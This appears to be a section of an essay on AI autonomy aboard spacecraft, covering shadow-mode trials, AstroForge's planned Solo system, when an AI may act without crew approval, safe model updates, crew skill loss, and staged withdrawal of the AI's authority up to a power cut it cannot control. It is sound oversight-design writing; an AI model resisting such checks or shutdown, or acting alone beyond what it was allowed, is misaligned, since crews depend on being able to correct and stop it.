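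Shadow mode removes some of the doubts about simulator tests because the data and faults are real. For a fair comparison, the crew should not see the AI's answer until they have made their own decision. Disagreements need investigation, since the AI may have been right.

A shadow trial cannot show how the AI would handle the results of its own actions. Suppose it would have closed a valve that the crew left open. From then on, the temperatures result from the crew's choice, and nobody can tell whether the AI would have detected and corrected its mistake. Emergencies are also too rare to provide much evidence. If the AI responded correctly in shadow mode to all of the nearly 90 Class 2 alarms expected on a voyage, engineers could claim only that its failure rate was below about 3 per cent.

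AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans to run its autonomy system, Solo, in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, an uncrewed probe (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Solo will then control another probe, Autonomy-1, which the company wants to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after separation (Wall, 2026).

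The trial has not begun. DeepSpace-2 is due to travel with the Moon lander IM-3, and Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in October that IM-3's launch had slipped into 2027. Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* (2026) gives the planned launch as March or April. AstroForge advertises a 2027 launch on its home page, although an older line there still lists the end of 2026. If Autonomy-1 keeps its own 2027 date, the company will have at most ten months of shadow data from deep space before it hands over control. That may be reasonable for a cheap uncrewed probe, but it would be a very short trial for a crewed ship.

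### The case for more autonomy

Some faults must be handled before a person has time to approve the response. Hodson and colleagues advise designers to rely more on onboard autonomy and less on operator intervention when a fault's time to effect is short. The crew may also be asleep, ill or busy with another emergency.

Suppose an AI that acts alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and crew review raises this to 95 per cent. If waking someone and getting approval takes so long that one response in five comes too late, only 76 per cent of cases end well, which is worse than letting the AI act alone. In this example, review is worthwhile only if the delay makes fewer than about one response in 19 too late.

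The answer changes if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent without the crew noticing. With the crew's check, 80 per cent of decisions are right and 64 per cent are both right and in time, compared with 60 per cent when the AI acts alone. The case for letting the AI act alone is therefore strongest when the response is urgent and the crew can verify that the AI still performs well.

People also make mistakes. Jim Lovell erased Apollo 8's navigation alignment with one wrong entry, and an astronaut who can override the computer can reject a correct response. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator can introduce dangerous failures. They add that excessive demands for proof may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks.

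Depending on Earth also has weaknesses. NASA is developing AstroNav, software that updates a spacecraft's navigation on board, because radio networks are becoming congested as missions multiply and travel farther. NASA plans to test it on CAPSTONE 02, a mission to lunar orbit due to launch in late 2027.

Crews most need an AI's help with faults that nobody foresaw. Wu and Vera summarise a 2018 NASA meeting at which 59 specialists discussed how crews could handle faults alone. Tools at the time could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and people supplied the creative thinking. Language models have since become much more general and can propose causes that match no stored case. If a Mars crew faces such a fault while solar conjunction blocks contact with Earth, even an AI that is right only half the time could give them ideas to test that they would not have thought of alone.

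### Authority over a three-year voyage

An update to the AI weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because those tests were run on the old version. An update that improves most answers may still spoil a few that used to be right. The crew will still want some updates, such as one that corrects a mistake engineers on Earth have found.

To update the computer safely, the crew checks that the file arrived intact and installs it on a second computer while the old version keeps working. They run a fixed set of test cases, then run the new version in shadow mode for a few weeks. If they adopt it, they keep the old one in case they need to go back. They should not change versions shortly before an engine burn, an arrival or a blackout. Anderson recommends self-tests after every update and at regular intervals, and adds that the crew may need manual control during an update.

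If the ship can receive 720 megabytes a day, the rate assumed earlier for its log, a complete 13-gigabyte model would take 18 days to arrive. Engineers could send smaller corrections much faster.

Anderson expects the AI to keep learning during the mission. That would make it more useful as the ship ages, but the crew could never finish testing a model that changes every day. A better plan is to store new data during the voyage and include it in occasional updates.

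The crew may also become less able to take over from the AI. Anderson warns that people who rely heavily on an AI may lose the problem-solving skills and knowledge of procedures they would need if it failed. This is plausible, though the survey did not measure it. The physical effects of spaceflight may also make taking over harder. Anderson describes a study at NASA's Johnson Space Center of how spaceflight affects astronauts' ability to take manual control in a simulated lunar landing.

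Switching the AI off can be the wrong decision if the crew has lost skill by relying on it. In the earlier example, a crew that is right 70 per cent of the time and cannot check the AI's answers should stop using an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time. But if two years of reliance have cut the crew's accuracy to 50 per cent, it will do worse without the AI.

Regular practice without the AI can slow and measure this decline. The crew might spend half a day each month working alone, doing routine tasks on the real ship and handling ten urgent faults on a simulator. If they solved 30 of the 60 faults in half a year, their true accuracy would probably be between 37 and 63 per cent, clear evidence of a fall from 70 per cent. They would also learn which tasks nobody remembers how to do. The conventional alarms stay on throughout, and any real alarm ends the exercise.

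A crew can manage without the AI for half a day much more easily than for a month. Suppose the AI does work that would take people 40 hours a day, such as watching trends, searching records and planning repairs. Four astronauts working 8 hours each have only 32 hours between them, and they already have other jobs to do. If they switch off a suspect AI, they may avoid an occasional wrong diagnosis but regularly miss faults.

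The crew can withdraw the AI's authority in stages. They first block its commands and let conventional controllers take over the equipment it was running. If they still doubt it, they stop using its advice on the affected system but let it keep searching manuals and flagging trends, which is work they can check. They cut its power, using a switch it cannot control, only if it interferes with other equipment or its help is no longer worth the trouble.

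Before launch, engineers should write down which of the AI's tasks the crew would take over after a complete shutdown and which they would drop. Checks of air, cooling and power come first. Scientific work and most inventory keeping can stop for a month. The crew should rehearse this reduced routine for several days while they are still close enough to Earth for mission control to take over any tasks they can't manage.
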